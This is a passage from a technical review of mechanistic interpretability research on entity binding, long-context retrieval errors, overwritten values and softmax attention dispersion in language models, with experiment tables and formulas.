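σ(p) = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ,

and a softmax over the scores gives the probabilities.

The patched question about Tim makes a convenient example, with p = 2, l = 1 and r = 3. The numbers here are only illustrative. Let w_pos be 10, w_lex 2 and w_ref 0.5, since a question whose answer comes last relies little on the reflexive mechanism. With σ = 1, the curve has a height of 0.40 at its center, 0.24 one place away and 0.05 two places away. The scores are then:

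- ale: 2.42 + 2 = 4.42
- jam: 3.99
- pie: 2.42 + 0.5 = 2.92
- tea: 0.54

The first row of the table turns these scores into probabilities, and the other rows change one or two assumptions.

| | ale | jam | pie | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred position (σ = 1), mechanisms disagree | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Sharp position (σ = 0.5), mechanisms disagree | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
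| Blurred position, all three indicate jam | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

When the mechanisms point to different entities, a sharp position code determines the model's answer, as it does at the ends of a real list. If the position code is blurred, the lexical mechanism determines the answer instead. In an unpatched run, all three mechanisms point to the same entity, so even a blurred position code contributes to a confident answer.

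The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B on the music task with 20 groups. For each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, they ran 150 patches and averaged the probabilities. They fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations and kept the rest for validation and testing. The formula has only 44 adjustable numbers, so it can't have memorized the data. The table gives the similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's output, using the same measure as the pronoun study.

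| Version of the formula | Answer first in clause | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Full mixture with exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
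| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for all groups | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average the full mixture scores 0.95, exact position alone 0.44 and a uniform guess 0.50. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call exact position "the prevailing view" and treat its score, which is below that of a uniform guess, as a refutation. Exact position certainly fails to describe a 20-group list, but much of the failure comes from requiring the position to be exact. A forecast that puts all its weight on one group scores badly whenever the model spreads its probability over several. If the positional term can spread its weight over nearby positions, it scores 0.76 on average by itself. Removing it from the mixture also lowers the score more than removing either of the other two terms, except that removing the reflexive term lowers it about as much when the answer comes first.

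The ablations match the patching results for the other two terms. The lexical term is nearly useless when the answer comes first, and the reflexive term is nearly useless when it comes last. In Qwen2.5-7B, the full mixture scored 0.92 to 0.94 on the same task. Exact position scored 0.53 to 0.56, about the same as a uniform guess, so this model evidently has a better position code than Gemma-2-2B.

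The formula adds up the mechanisms' effects and leaves out the interactions that the researchers observed between them. When the lexical and positional mechanisms indicate nearby groups, the lexical peak grows and the positional one shrinks. A nearby reflexive peak suppresses the lexical one. The high similarity scores suggest that these interactions matter little for the average prediction.

### Ten thousand tokens and "lost in the middle"

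Ordinary documents rarely consist of 20 similar clauses in a row. To make the input more like ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, or about 10,000 in total. The filler, such as "this is a known fact", mentioned nothing the model had to track. They then repeated the patching on Gemma-2-2B with the boxes task.

Little changed until the text was about ten times its original length. Then the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, even though the position code was also getting worse. At 10,000 tokens, position had almost no influence for groups in the first half of the list, except the first group, and had more influence in the second half.

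The researchers suggest that this might explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which a language model uses information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information near the beginning or end. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical test. The model gets a question and 20 documents, only one of which contains the answer, and that document is placed first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. If this explanation is right, the model fails in the middle because its position code is blurred there and the lexical mechanism, which normally makes up for this, is too weak over the long distance.

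The idea is plausible, but the padding test supports it only indirectly, because it measured how the model responds to patches, not how often it answers correctly without them. The location also doesn't quite match, since position was weakest across the whole first half after the first group. A document test also has one relevant text and 19 irrelevant ones, whereas every clause in these lists has the same form as the right one. Zhou also proposes crowded position codes as a possible cause, again without testing long documents.

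*Lost in the Middle* (2025) gives a different explanation, based on what models learn to retrieve. Training on tasks that required recall from anywhere in a long text produced a preference for the beginning, while tasks that mostly required recent information produced a preference for the end. Training on both produced the U-shaped curve. Attention sinks, which draw weight to the first tokens, strengthened the preference for the beginning. On this account the bias is a reasonable adaptation to mixed demands, and the middle isn't lost from the model's memory. The two explanations are compatible, since training may reward precise codes at both ends of a text, and the blurred middle may be the internal form of that preference.

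### Blurred codes and divided weight

Gur-Arieh and colleagues recorded what models answered after a patch and how well a classifier could separate the positions. They did not measure how individual heads divided their weight, so their results don't establish that heads split their attention among the middle groups.

The results point to overlapping codes as the cause of the errors, with more groups doing harm mainly because they increase the overlap. If heads failed only because 20 candidates are too many for a softmax, the first, tenth and last groups would be affected equally, since each competes with 19 others, and wrong answers would be spread evenly over the list. Instead, the first and last groups are affected less than those in the middle, and the wrong answers cluster.

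Overlapping codes would produce split attention if the query for "tenth" matched the keys of the ninth, tenth and eleventh groups almost equally. But the same results could arise without any split if the pointer were always precise but often off by one. For example, if a head gave 0.9 of its weight to the ninth group in half of the runs and 0.9 to the eleventh in the other half, the average would be broad even though the weight was concentrated on one group in each run. The logit curves and the data behind the mixture formula are all averages over many runs, so they can't distinguish these cases. An experiment would have to record the weights in individual runs and check whether they are more evenly divided when the model's answer comes from a neighboring group.

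Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, came closer by looking inside single heads. They gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of nine objects in boxes and asked which box held one of them. They then selected the nine heads that attended to the correct box with an accuracy of at least 30%, where chance is 11%. To isolate the effect of order, they compared how queries relate to keys whose order matches with how they relate to keys whose order doesn't. They did the same for the object's identity. This divides a head's query into three parts, and the score of box i becomes

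sᵢ = kᵢ · (q_order + q_lexical + q_rest) / √D.

Order took up only two or three dimensions, while lexical identity took up nine or ten. The researchers then swapped parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either the order part or the lexical part moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. One head can therefore use both mechanisms at once, so the mixing that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe can happen inside a head, before the softmax.

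This helps show how a blurred position code and a sharp lexical one would work together. Suppose the order part gives three neighboring boxes equal scores, so each gets a third of the weight they share. If the lexical part adds 3 to the correct box's score, its share rises to 0.91. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the order part of a head's score favored one wrong box and the lexical part favored another. They point out that such errors may go unnoticed after the softmax because the weight on the wrong boxes can be tiny. They did not examine long lists, or whether a head's divided weight leads to wrong answers.

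A related memory test shows that answers can cluster around the right place without divided weight. In the N-back task, a model reads a series of items and has to say whether the current one matches the item N places back. Most errors occur on items that match a neighboring place instead, which resembles the clustering in long lists. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters to see whether attention fails to focus on exactly the right place, or finds it and other items then interfere with the decision. When the models missed a match, the heads responsible for the task usually did attend to the right item, which supports interference after retrieval. A very small transformer with a single attention layer did have trouble focusing, but adding a second layer removed the problem.

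The N-back task has no names, so a model can't use lexical matching, and the result may not apply to named entities like Ann and Tim. But the result does mean that answers scattered around the right position aren't sufficient evidence of split attention.

### Ordinary errors and ordinary text

A study of natural mistakes would need lists that models get wrong without a patch, which are easy to find for small models. For *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of entities, each paired with a one-word value, followed by distracting text and a request for one of the values. Recall declined gradually as the list grew. For models with up to three billion parameters, the list length at which recall had fallen halfway to chance grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so a model ten times larger would reach that point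 with a list about 6.6 times as long.

A broader test that included older models showed that size alone doesn't determine how many pairs a model can handle. Pythia models reached the halfway point at three to six pairs whether they had 410 million parameters or 12 billion, while Qwen2.5-3B hadn't reached it even at the test's maximum of 24. The decline alone doesn't reveal its cause, and Ravulapalli and Chadha don't claim that it does. They report recall by the number of pairs, not by the position of the queried pair, so their curves don't show whether the failures were concentrated in the middle.

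The lists probably make the lexical and reflexive mechanisms look better than they would in ordinary text. Every entity in the lists is distinct, so a pointer to "Ann" or "pie" has exactly one match. In ordinary text, Ann may appear in several clauses, two people may love pie, and a pronoun may replace a name. A lexical query would then match several places, and its sharply peaked attention could split among them. The filler sentences don't test this, because the researchers wrote them to contain no competing matches.

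Real text also links each entity to more than one thing. Dai and colleagues, who found the grid of people and relations, note that it remains open whether the three mechanisms work in longer passages with several relations per entity. Zhou tested a small case with four facts about two people, each of whom eats one thing and carries another. Rearranging the facts required a different vector, chosen to match the new order. With that vector, Qwen switched to the intended person 70% of the time and Llama only 16%, and Llama's switches from eating to carrying almost never worked. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between the facts, the vectors worked in 45% of cases in Qwen, 42% in Gemma and 14% in Llama. The position code carries over to more natural prose, but models probably depend on it less there than these lists suggest.

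## Swapped objects, overwritten values and repeated requests

In the earlier examples with boxes and lists, the wrong candidates were never correct. But facts can change partway through a text. If Ann moves from Paris to Rome, "Paris" remains in the text after it stops being the right answer to where she lives, and a head that matches on Ann's name will find both cities. In other texts, the same request appears several times in identical words, and only the order distinguishes the occurrences.

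### Swapping the contents of two boxes

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models a prompt that puts a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, swaps the items in R and S, and then asks what Box R contains. The correct answer is "sock", and the strongest competing answer is "rabbit", which was correct before the swap.

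A model could update its record of the boxes as soon as it reads the swap, so that R is now bound to the sock. Or it could keep the original bindings and apply the swap only when it answers. In the second case, if the three pairs have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, the swap exchanges 0 and 1. When asked about R, the model starts with ID 0, changes it to 1, and retrieves the sock, which still has ID 1.

Oh and Demberg found more support for the second account. They patched the residual stream between prompts that differed only in the queried box, its swap partner or the object. Information about the sock went directly from its original token to the end of the prompt, as it does for objects that stay in their boxes. If the model had rewritten the contents of Box R, that information should have passed through a later box token. Information about the boxes mattered mainly from the swap sentence onward.

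They also compared patching the period after the swap with patching the final colon, where the model answers. Patching the colon had a stronger effect, and a more consistent one across questions about all three boxes. But the comparison is biased toward the colon because it comes after the question and is closest to the output. An updated record could also be spread across several tokens, and patching one period would miss it.

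### The rebinding circuit

Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find a small set of heads that carries out the swap in Gemma-2-9B. Some heads pass on information about the swap, and others use it to find the right earlier box. A group of "dereferencer" heads at the colon reads the resulting binding and directs the answer retrievers to "sock". The table compares each model's circuit with the full model and with random sets of heads of the same size. With three boxes, chance is 0.33.

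| Model | Heads in circuit | Full model | Circuit alone | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

To test whether the dereferencers select an object by where they attend, the researchers replaced these heads' attention pattern with one from a prompt where the correct object comes first in the list. In Gemma-2-9B, this change to attention alone raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt and the one Box R held before the swap, by 6.79.

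Oh and Demberg next tested how these heads find the right place. They estimated the direction in query space that separates one binding ID from another, and did the same for keys. If the head matches IDs, shifting either the query or the keys should redirect its attention, and shifting both should have no net effect. The table gives the change in the log ratio of attention between the new target and the original one.

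| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as predicted. A change of 2.66 multiplies the ratio by about 14, and shifting both the keys and the query cancels the effect. The effects in Gemma-3-12B have the right signs but are very small. In the Llama models, only shifting the keys has much effect, and shifting the query as well doesn't cancel it. Oh and Demberg conclude that both families apply the swap at readout but implement it differently. However, their method assumes that the IDs are simple directions, so it may instead be missing the relevant part of Llama's queries.

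In Gemma-2-9B, the attention weight on a box label evidently contributes little to the choice of object. Shifting only the keys at the box tokens changed the log ratio by 1.92, but changed the difference between the two objects' logits by just 0.04. Shifting the keys at the object tokens changed the log ratio by a similar amount, 2.25, but changed the logit difference by 4.35.

The circuit explains how models get the swap right but doesn't explain their errors. Both Gemma models answered every question correctly. Llama-3.2-3B got 29% wrong, and it showed much the same intervention effects when the researchers kept only its correct answers. They did not study how its heads divided their weight when it answered incorrectly. They also note that the main task has a single swap, single-token objects and boxes with alphabetical names, and that the circuits may leave out backup heads. The central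 patching results did hold with five boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap.

### Removing an object

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reaches a similar conclusion for objects put into, removed from or moved between boxes. In CodeLlama-13B, classifiers could read the contents of the queried box from the last token with accuracy near 0.9, but they located objects across all the boxes with accuracy below 0.3. The model seems to gather the relevant operations in parallel once the question appears.

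Removal works differently from a swap. The model attaches a "remove tag" to the object, which later makes the object less likely as an answer. Erasing this tag at the object token restored the object as an answer, but erasing the removal information at the box token did not. The model therefore suppresses the object for every box, not just the one it was removed from.

This predicts specific errors, and the researchers tested these predictions on 300 new prompts of each kind. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

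| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove" names a box that never held the object | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes an object and puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag repaired between 59% and 74% of the errors in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag helps cause them. In the third it repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's errors, perhaps because the model also has to work out which operation came last. These errors don't require any split in attention, since the tag would count against the right object even if a head put all its weight there.

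A model can store more information about an update than it uses. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) examined the keys and values that a model stores while reading an assignment such as "a = b + 1". The new value of a could be recovered from these entries, but the ordinary model used them to select which visible line to read.

### Many values for the same key

A swap leaves one outdated answer. When many earlier items make the latest harder to recall, psychologists call the effect proactive interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this by giving models a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each key received between 3 and 400 values, randomly interleaved with updates to the other keys. The models then had to give the last value of every key.

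Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. For most medium-sized models it reached zero by 400 updates, while the largest models stayed fairly accurate. When all the updates to one key came in a block, accuracy stayed near perfect up to some threshold and then collapsed. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun also tested prompts of fixed length. Every prompt had 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of keys in the question varied. Llama-4 Maverick was nearly always right when asked about two keys, but its accuracy was below 5% when asked about all 46. Since the prompt length and the number of old values per key were the same in both conditions, neither length alone nor competition among old values for a single head's weight can explain the difference. The added difficulty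 came from tracking and reporting more keys.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) controls better for length by reassigning one variable repeatedly and filling the rest of the prompt with unrelated lines. At matched lengths, Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect without reassignments and got worse as old values replaced the filler. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters made errors when the prompt contained 64 old values, but correctly answered every 320-line prompt without reassignments.

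### Which old values come back

A preference for the latest mention often caused errors in pronoun choice, but here it would give the right answer. Models still make errors, and these differ between studies. Wang and Sun found that the wrong answers were at first values from just before the last one, then came from further back as the number of updates grew. At the highest loads, models often returned values that had never appeared, along with some of the earliest ones. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, 331 of Qwen's 333 errors were old values of the right variable, and the most recent old value was more common than chance would predict.

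Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the last value in the same streams. With 300 values per key, average accuracy was about 25% for the first and 3% for the last. When models got the last value wrong, they gave an earlier value of the same key 56% of the time and no value 43% of the time. With three values per key, the wrong answers came mostly from the start of the stream, but with more values their average position moved to the middle. That average could mean the errors were spread evenly or clustered at both ends.

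All 39 models did better on the first value, though the gap varied widely. Chattaraj and Raj summarize each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 for first values and 170 for last, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22. A score of 22.0 is what a model gets if it is always right with three values and never right with ten or more, and o4-mini has exactly the same score. Such a sudden and total failure may reflect unusable responses more than interference. (Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 could pick the current value out of 256 old ones in all 36 of their prompts.)

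Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention favors early tokens and that the softmax forces a choice between the first and the last value, though they acknowledge that they haven't checked this in the models' attention. In their results, sessions with 200 or more values per key tended to be either more than 85% or less than 5% correct. If the heads made an independent choice for each of the 46 keys, most sessions would fall in between. The split suggests a broader cause shared by the keys, such as the model failing to identify which part of the stream is current.

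This explanation fits the results of two of the methods Wang and Sun tried for improving accuracy. Adding an instruction mid-stream to forget a key's earlier values hardly raised accuracy, and errors then clustered around the instruction. Adding a fake exchange, in which the user asked for the values so far and the assistant answered, helped much more. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it normally did on 30 to 45. The exchange may have given the later updates a context distinct from that of the earlier ones, but Wang and Sun tested only the answers, so the effect on attention is unknown.

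### Inside models that return old values

Guo and colleagues examined models' internal activations, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the very small Pythia-160M. They used dialogues in which a user changes a preference, for example from visual learning to reading. When Qwen answered with an outdated preference, a classifier applied to its last layer still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%. The average was 82% for Llama, and 3 to 6% with shuffled labels. Both models' last layers therefore still contained information about the update, although the classifier can't show that the models used it.

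They then measured the share of attention that went to old values:

old share = A_old / (A_old + A_current),

where A is the total weight on the positions of each kind. In Qwen this share was 19 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers, after adjustment for prompt length.

To test whether the old values cause the errors, they took 120 failed prompts and made successful versions by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. Copying the keys at the old values from the successful runs into the failed ones restored 49% of the gap between the logits of the current and old answers. Copying the keys at the current value made the gap worse. The error depends on how well the old values match the query, not on a weak match for the current one. In Pythia, removing the heads that most promoted old values corrected 38% of these errors in new examples, while removing random heads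 from the same layers corrected 9%.

This is the most direct evidence so far that attention to rival candidates can produce a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues' explanation needs some care. It uses a simplified one-layer model in which the probability of copying a value equals its attention weight. As in any softmax, each added old value lowers the current value's share, and the old values together can get most of the weight.

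But the model has to answer with one value, so the total weight on the old values doesn't by itself determine whether the answer is right. Suppose the current value leads each of 16 different old values by a margin of 2. It gets 0.32 of the weight, and each old value gets 0.04, for a total of 0.68. A model that chooses its words at random in these proportions would usually give an old value. A model that always gives the most probable word would still be right, because the current value has much more weight than any single old value.

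For the second kind of model, an old value has to outweigh the current one by itself. Repetition can make this happen, because the weights on two mentions of the same word add up, as they did for the two "jams" earlier. When the user mentioned an old preference again near the question, Qwen gave an old value in 76 to 95% of cases, almost always the repeated one. With the number of mentions fixed, moving a reminder that was explicitly about the past closer to the question raised these errors from 15% to 37%, so position matters too. GPT-4o made none in either condition.

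Chance differences in the scores could also make accuracy fall as the list of old values grows, even if the head puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring value. If each old value has an independent 2% chance of outscoring the current one, the probability that at least one does is 18% with 10 old values and 87% with 100. To distinguish this explanation from split weight, researchers would have to measure the weight on the strongest old value in each failed run, not just the total across old values.

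### Redirecting the weight

Guo and colleagues also tried to repair the errors. In selected heads at the last position, they added a number β to the scores of the current value and subtracted it from the scores of the old ones. This multiplies the ratio of the current value's weight to the old values' weight by e^(2β). With β adjusted to each prompt, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 16% to 95%. Four other models gained between 45 and 76 points, and all five kept at least 98% of their correct answers. Changing random heads or random positions helped less.

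The method relies on a program that can already identify the current value, so it shows that attention can control the answer, not that the model could correct itself. It also works less well on some models than others. In Qwen2.5-14B, a fixed β corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors, although restating the current value before the question brought the model's accuracy to 99%. *Learning to Forget* (2026) proposes a more permanent remedy, which adds modules to manage the stored keys and values of outdated entries.

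In Pythia, replacing the key at the update corrected 93% of errors when the question followed immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the dialogue came first, including another mention of the old value. What the user says later can therefore outweigh a good match at the update.

Recent models can still fail when the updates depend on each other. Guo and colleagues wrote logs with 2,048 operations that pass items between 16 slots, and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though the length limit cut off nine of Opus's responses. Both got all 40 right when the prompt gave the final state. These errors are weak evidence about split attention, because a model has to follow a long chain of moves, and one missed step is enough to make the answer wrong. No one has examined the attention heads of either model on this task.

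### Requests in identical words

Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) gives the model even less help than a test with overwritten values, because the question's wording fits several earlier requests and only their order identifies the right one. According to *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), the test dates from 2024 and is the basis of several later ones, including OpenAI's. The model reads a long conversation in which a user asks for essays, poems and other texts, sometimes repeating a request. For example, the user might ask for a poem about rain four times and get a different poem each time. The model then has to reproduce a specific one, such as the third. *TrajLong* (2026) describes versions with two, four and eight copies of the request, and says the model has to begin its answer with a required prefix.

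The best models of 2025 could already handle two copies. On conversations of up to 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* lists GPT-5 at 95%, although the nine models listed averaged 53%. The models' developers reported all nine scores. The four-copy version gets less attention, and the 2026 comparisons concentrate on eight copies in much longer conversations. The March blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and the software vendor CodingFleet collected scores for several models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports the newest scores.

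| Model | Length in tokens | Score with eight copies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
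| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |

Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%. The strongest model has therefore nearly solved the test, at least as measured by its developer at the highest reasoning effort. Progress has been uneven, since the two Claude scores in the table fell from one version to the next, though they come from different sources and may not be fully comparable.

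These scores all measure final answers, and none of these sources examines attention heads. A low score could mean that a head split its weight among eight identical requests, that the model miscounted them, or that its codes for "fourth" and "fifth" were too similar, like the codes for positions in the middle of a long list. At high reasoning effort, a model might write out the requests and number them, which would make the task easier under any of these explanations.

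Research on counting suggests that both divided and concentrated attention are useful. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied how a small model counts repeated items. It scores a head by how evenly it covers them. If the head gives the N occurrences a total weight M, and H is the entropy of how it divides that weight, then

breadth = M · exp(H) / N.

A head that puts a total weight of 0.8 on four occurrences scores 0.8 if it spreads the weight equally and 0.2 if it attends to just one. Switching off each kind of head gave evidence that the broadest heads contribute to the final count and that targeted heads help find the next item. A head that divides its weight among eight identical requests might therefore be helping to count them, while another head retrieves the right response.

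The types of errors could help distinguish the explanations. Counting mistakes and overlapping position codes should both tend to produce the response next to the right one, while an even split of attention should make all eight about equally likely. An even split probably wouldn't produce a mixture of the eight poems, because once the model has written the first line of one, that line matches only one earlier poem and induction heads can copy the rest. A model whose attention was divided at the first word could therefore reproduce the wrong poem perfectly. Researchers could also keep the conversation unchanged and ask for the same poem by a detail that appears in no other, such as a bicycle. If accuracy recovered, the difficulty would lie in counting the requests or representing their order, not in retrieving a response from a conversation of that length.

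## Picking one item from sets of thousands

In a conversation with eight requests for the same kind of poem, a model faces both similar candidates and hundreds of thousands of other tokens, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two caused it. Maximum retrieval is an artificial task that uses no text. A network receives a set of items, each with a priority and one of ten classes, and has to name the class of the item with the highest priority. Researchers can make the set a thousand times larger without changing the task.

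A larger set has more items competing for attention, and their priorities are closer together. The priorities are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the gap between the two highest of n items averages 1/(n + 1), which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00024 for 4,096. A network may therefore fail on large sets because its attention is spread over too many items or because the highest priorities are too close to distinguish.

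### The dispersion theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight falls in proportion to 1/n. Let m and M be the lowest and highest scores that any item can get, and let δ = M − m be the spread. The temperature θ is a number that divides every score before the softmax, and in ordinary attention it is 1. The top of the softmax fraction is then at most exp(M/θ), and each of the n terms in the sum below it is at least exp(m/θ). Any item's weight w therefore satisfies

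w ≤ exp(M/θ) / (n · exp(m/θ)) = e^(δ/θ) / n.

Exchanging m and M gives a lower limit of e^(−δ/θ)/n. Both limits shrink as 1/n, so all the weights must too.

The scores in a transformer are bounded because its vocabulary is finite. Each layer either applies a continuous function to every position separately or takes weighted averages of vectors. A continuous function keeps a bounded set of vectors bounded, and an average is never longer than the longest vector it combines. The queries and keys therefore stay in a fixed region however long the text is. The theorem covers every softmax head that attends to the whole text at a temperature above zero.

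Attention need not spread thin over a large set if the scores can fall without limit. *SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the j-th key has a score of log(1/j²), and the first key keeps at least 6/π², or about 0.61, of the weight no matter how many others follow. Scores are also unbounded in models that use ALiBi, a position code that lowers a token's score by a fixed amount for each step of distance. This keeps weight on nearby tokens but doesn't help a head find a name that last appeared thousands of tokens ago.

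The theorem also doesn't specify how long a text must be before dispersion matters, which depends strongly on the spread. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.69 across its heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. A head gives its top-scoring token the most weight when all the other tokens have the lowest score. At this length, that maximum is 0.07 of the weight for a head with the average spread and 0.998 for a head with the largest. The text would have to reach about 2.6 million tokens before the maximum for the largest spread fell to a half.

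### From dispersion to a wrong answer

A small weight doesn't have to produce a wrong answer, since the best candidate still outweighs each of its rivals. Veličković and colleagues prove that errors must occur in a special case, where a set has one item of high value and n − 1 copies of a lower one. As n grows, the weight on the high item eventually becomes too small for the computer's number format to represent. The head's output is then the same as for a set with only the lower value, so the network must get one of the two sets wrong. With Gemma 2B's average spread and a precision of one part in a thousand, this happens at about 300,000 items.

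Errors can begin much earlier in maximum retrieval because the rivals share only ten classes, and the weights of items in the same class add up. With 4,096 items, each class would hold about 410 on average, and the largest would typically hold about 30 more than that by chance. If the weights were nearly even, a top item with ten times the weight of an ordinary rival would usually not make up that difference.

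Veličković and colleagues used a network with a single attention head, so that no other head could compensate. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items and tested it on sets up to a thousand times larger. The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs, where guessing would score 10%. The last column shows an adjustment they made to the temperature after training.

| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
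|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

With 16 items, the head put nearly all its weight on the correct one. As the sets grew, its weights became more even, as the theorem predicts.

They also asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in a list and measured the entropy of the heads in its first block, which is higher when a head spreads its weight more evenly. The entropy rose with the length of the list. This is weaker evidence than the single-head experiment, because a head that always spreads its weight evenly over n tokens has an entropy of log n, which rises with n even though the head never focused on anything. Heads in the first block are also unlikely to choose the largest number.

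### Dispersion without close rivals

The preprint *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, November 2026) distinguishes three ways attention can fail on large inputs. The first is dispersion, where an item loses weight to a growing number of rivals. The second is too little resolution, where the learned scores can't rank items that are very close. The third is carried error, which builds up in networks that apply the same block repeatedly.

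To isolate dispersion, Mohsenvand used the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each attribute, such as color or shape, is the same on all three or different on all three. The network receives one card and has to decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with it. The candidates are pairs of cards, so 8 cards give 28 candidates and 364 cards give 66,066. A correct pair always beats the nearest wrong one by the same margin, which was not true of the priorities.

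With weights set by hand, a layer whose temperature was tuned for 8 cards made its first errors at 48 cards. The errors disappeared when the temperature fell as the number of pairs P grew, according to

1/θ = ln(2P) / Δ,

where Δ is the margin. Each wrong pair then gets at most 1/(2P) of the right pair's weight, so all of them together get at most half of it. The right pair keeps at least two thirds of the total at any size.

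Trained networks also regained accuracy when Mohsenvand sharpened their attention. Six networks trained on 8 cards were right on 72.0% of deals with 364 cards. Multiplying their attention scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised this to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. Keeping only the best score, which is the same as a temperature of zero, gave 99.8%.

### Two networks at 4,096 items

Mohsenvand then trained two kinds of network on maximum retrieval and tested each with a soft reading, which uses the graded weights from training, and a cold reading, which uses a temperature of zero. The table gives accuracy on sets of 4,096 items.

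| Network | Soft reading | Cold reading |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the rivals that outrank each item | 42% | at least 99.96% |
| Gives each item a learned score | 17.6% | 36.3% |

Unlike an ordinary attention head, the counting network has a layer that compares the priorities of every pair of items exactly and then counts how many rivals outrank each one. The right item has a count of zero and the runner-up has a count of one. In the soft version, a rival that should count as 0 can instead count as a small fraction. The average contribution differed between classes by 0.0012 to 0.0027, which adds up to between 5 and 11 over 4,096 rivals and can easily outweigh the difference of one between the right item and the runner-up.

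The cold reading turns each comparison back into exactly 0 or 1 and chooses the item with the lowest count. This removes the small contributions, so the correct ranking, which the network already had, determines the answer. The problem resembles dispersion because thousands of items that should have no influence each have a little. But the cold reading changes the counting as well as the final choice, whereas lowering the temperature of the final softmax alone would leave the fractions in the counts.

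The other network replicates the one that Veličković and colleagues used. Its scores rise with priority within each class, but each class also has a small constant offset. Across 20 trained networks, the offsets differed by 0.0019 to 0.0060 of the priority range. These differences hardly matter among 16 items, where the top two priorities are 0.059 apart on average. Among 4,096 items, about 12 lie within 0.003 of the top priority, and the offsets often decide which of them gets the highest score.

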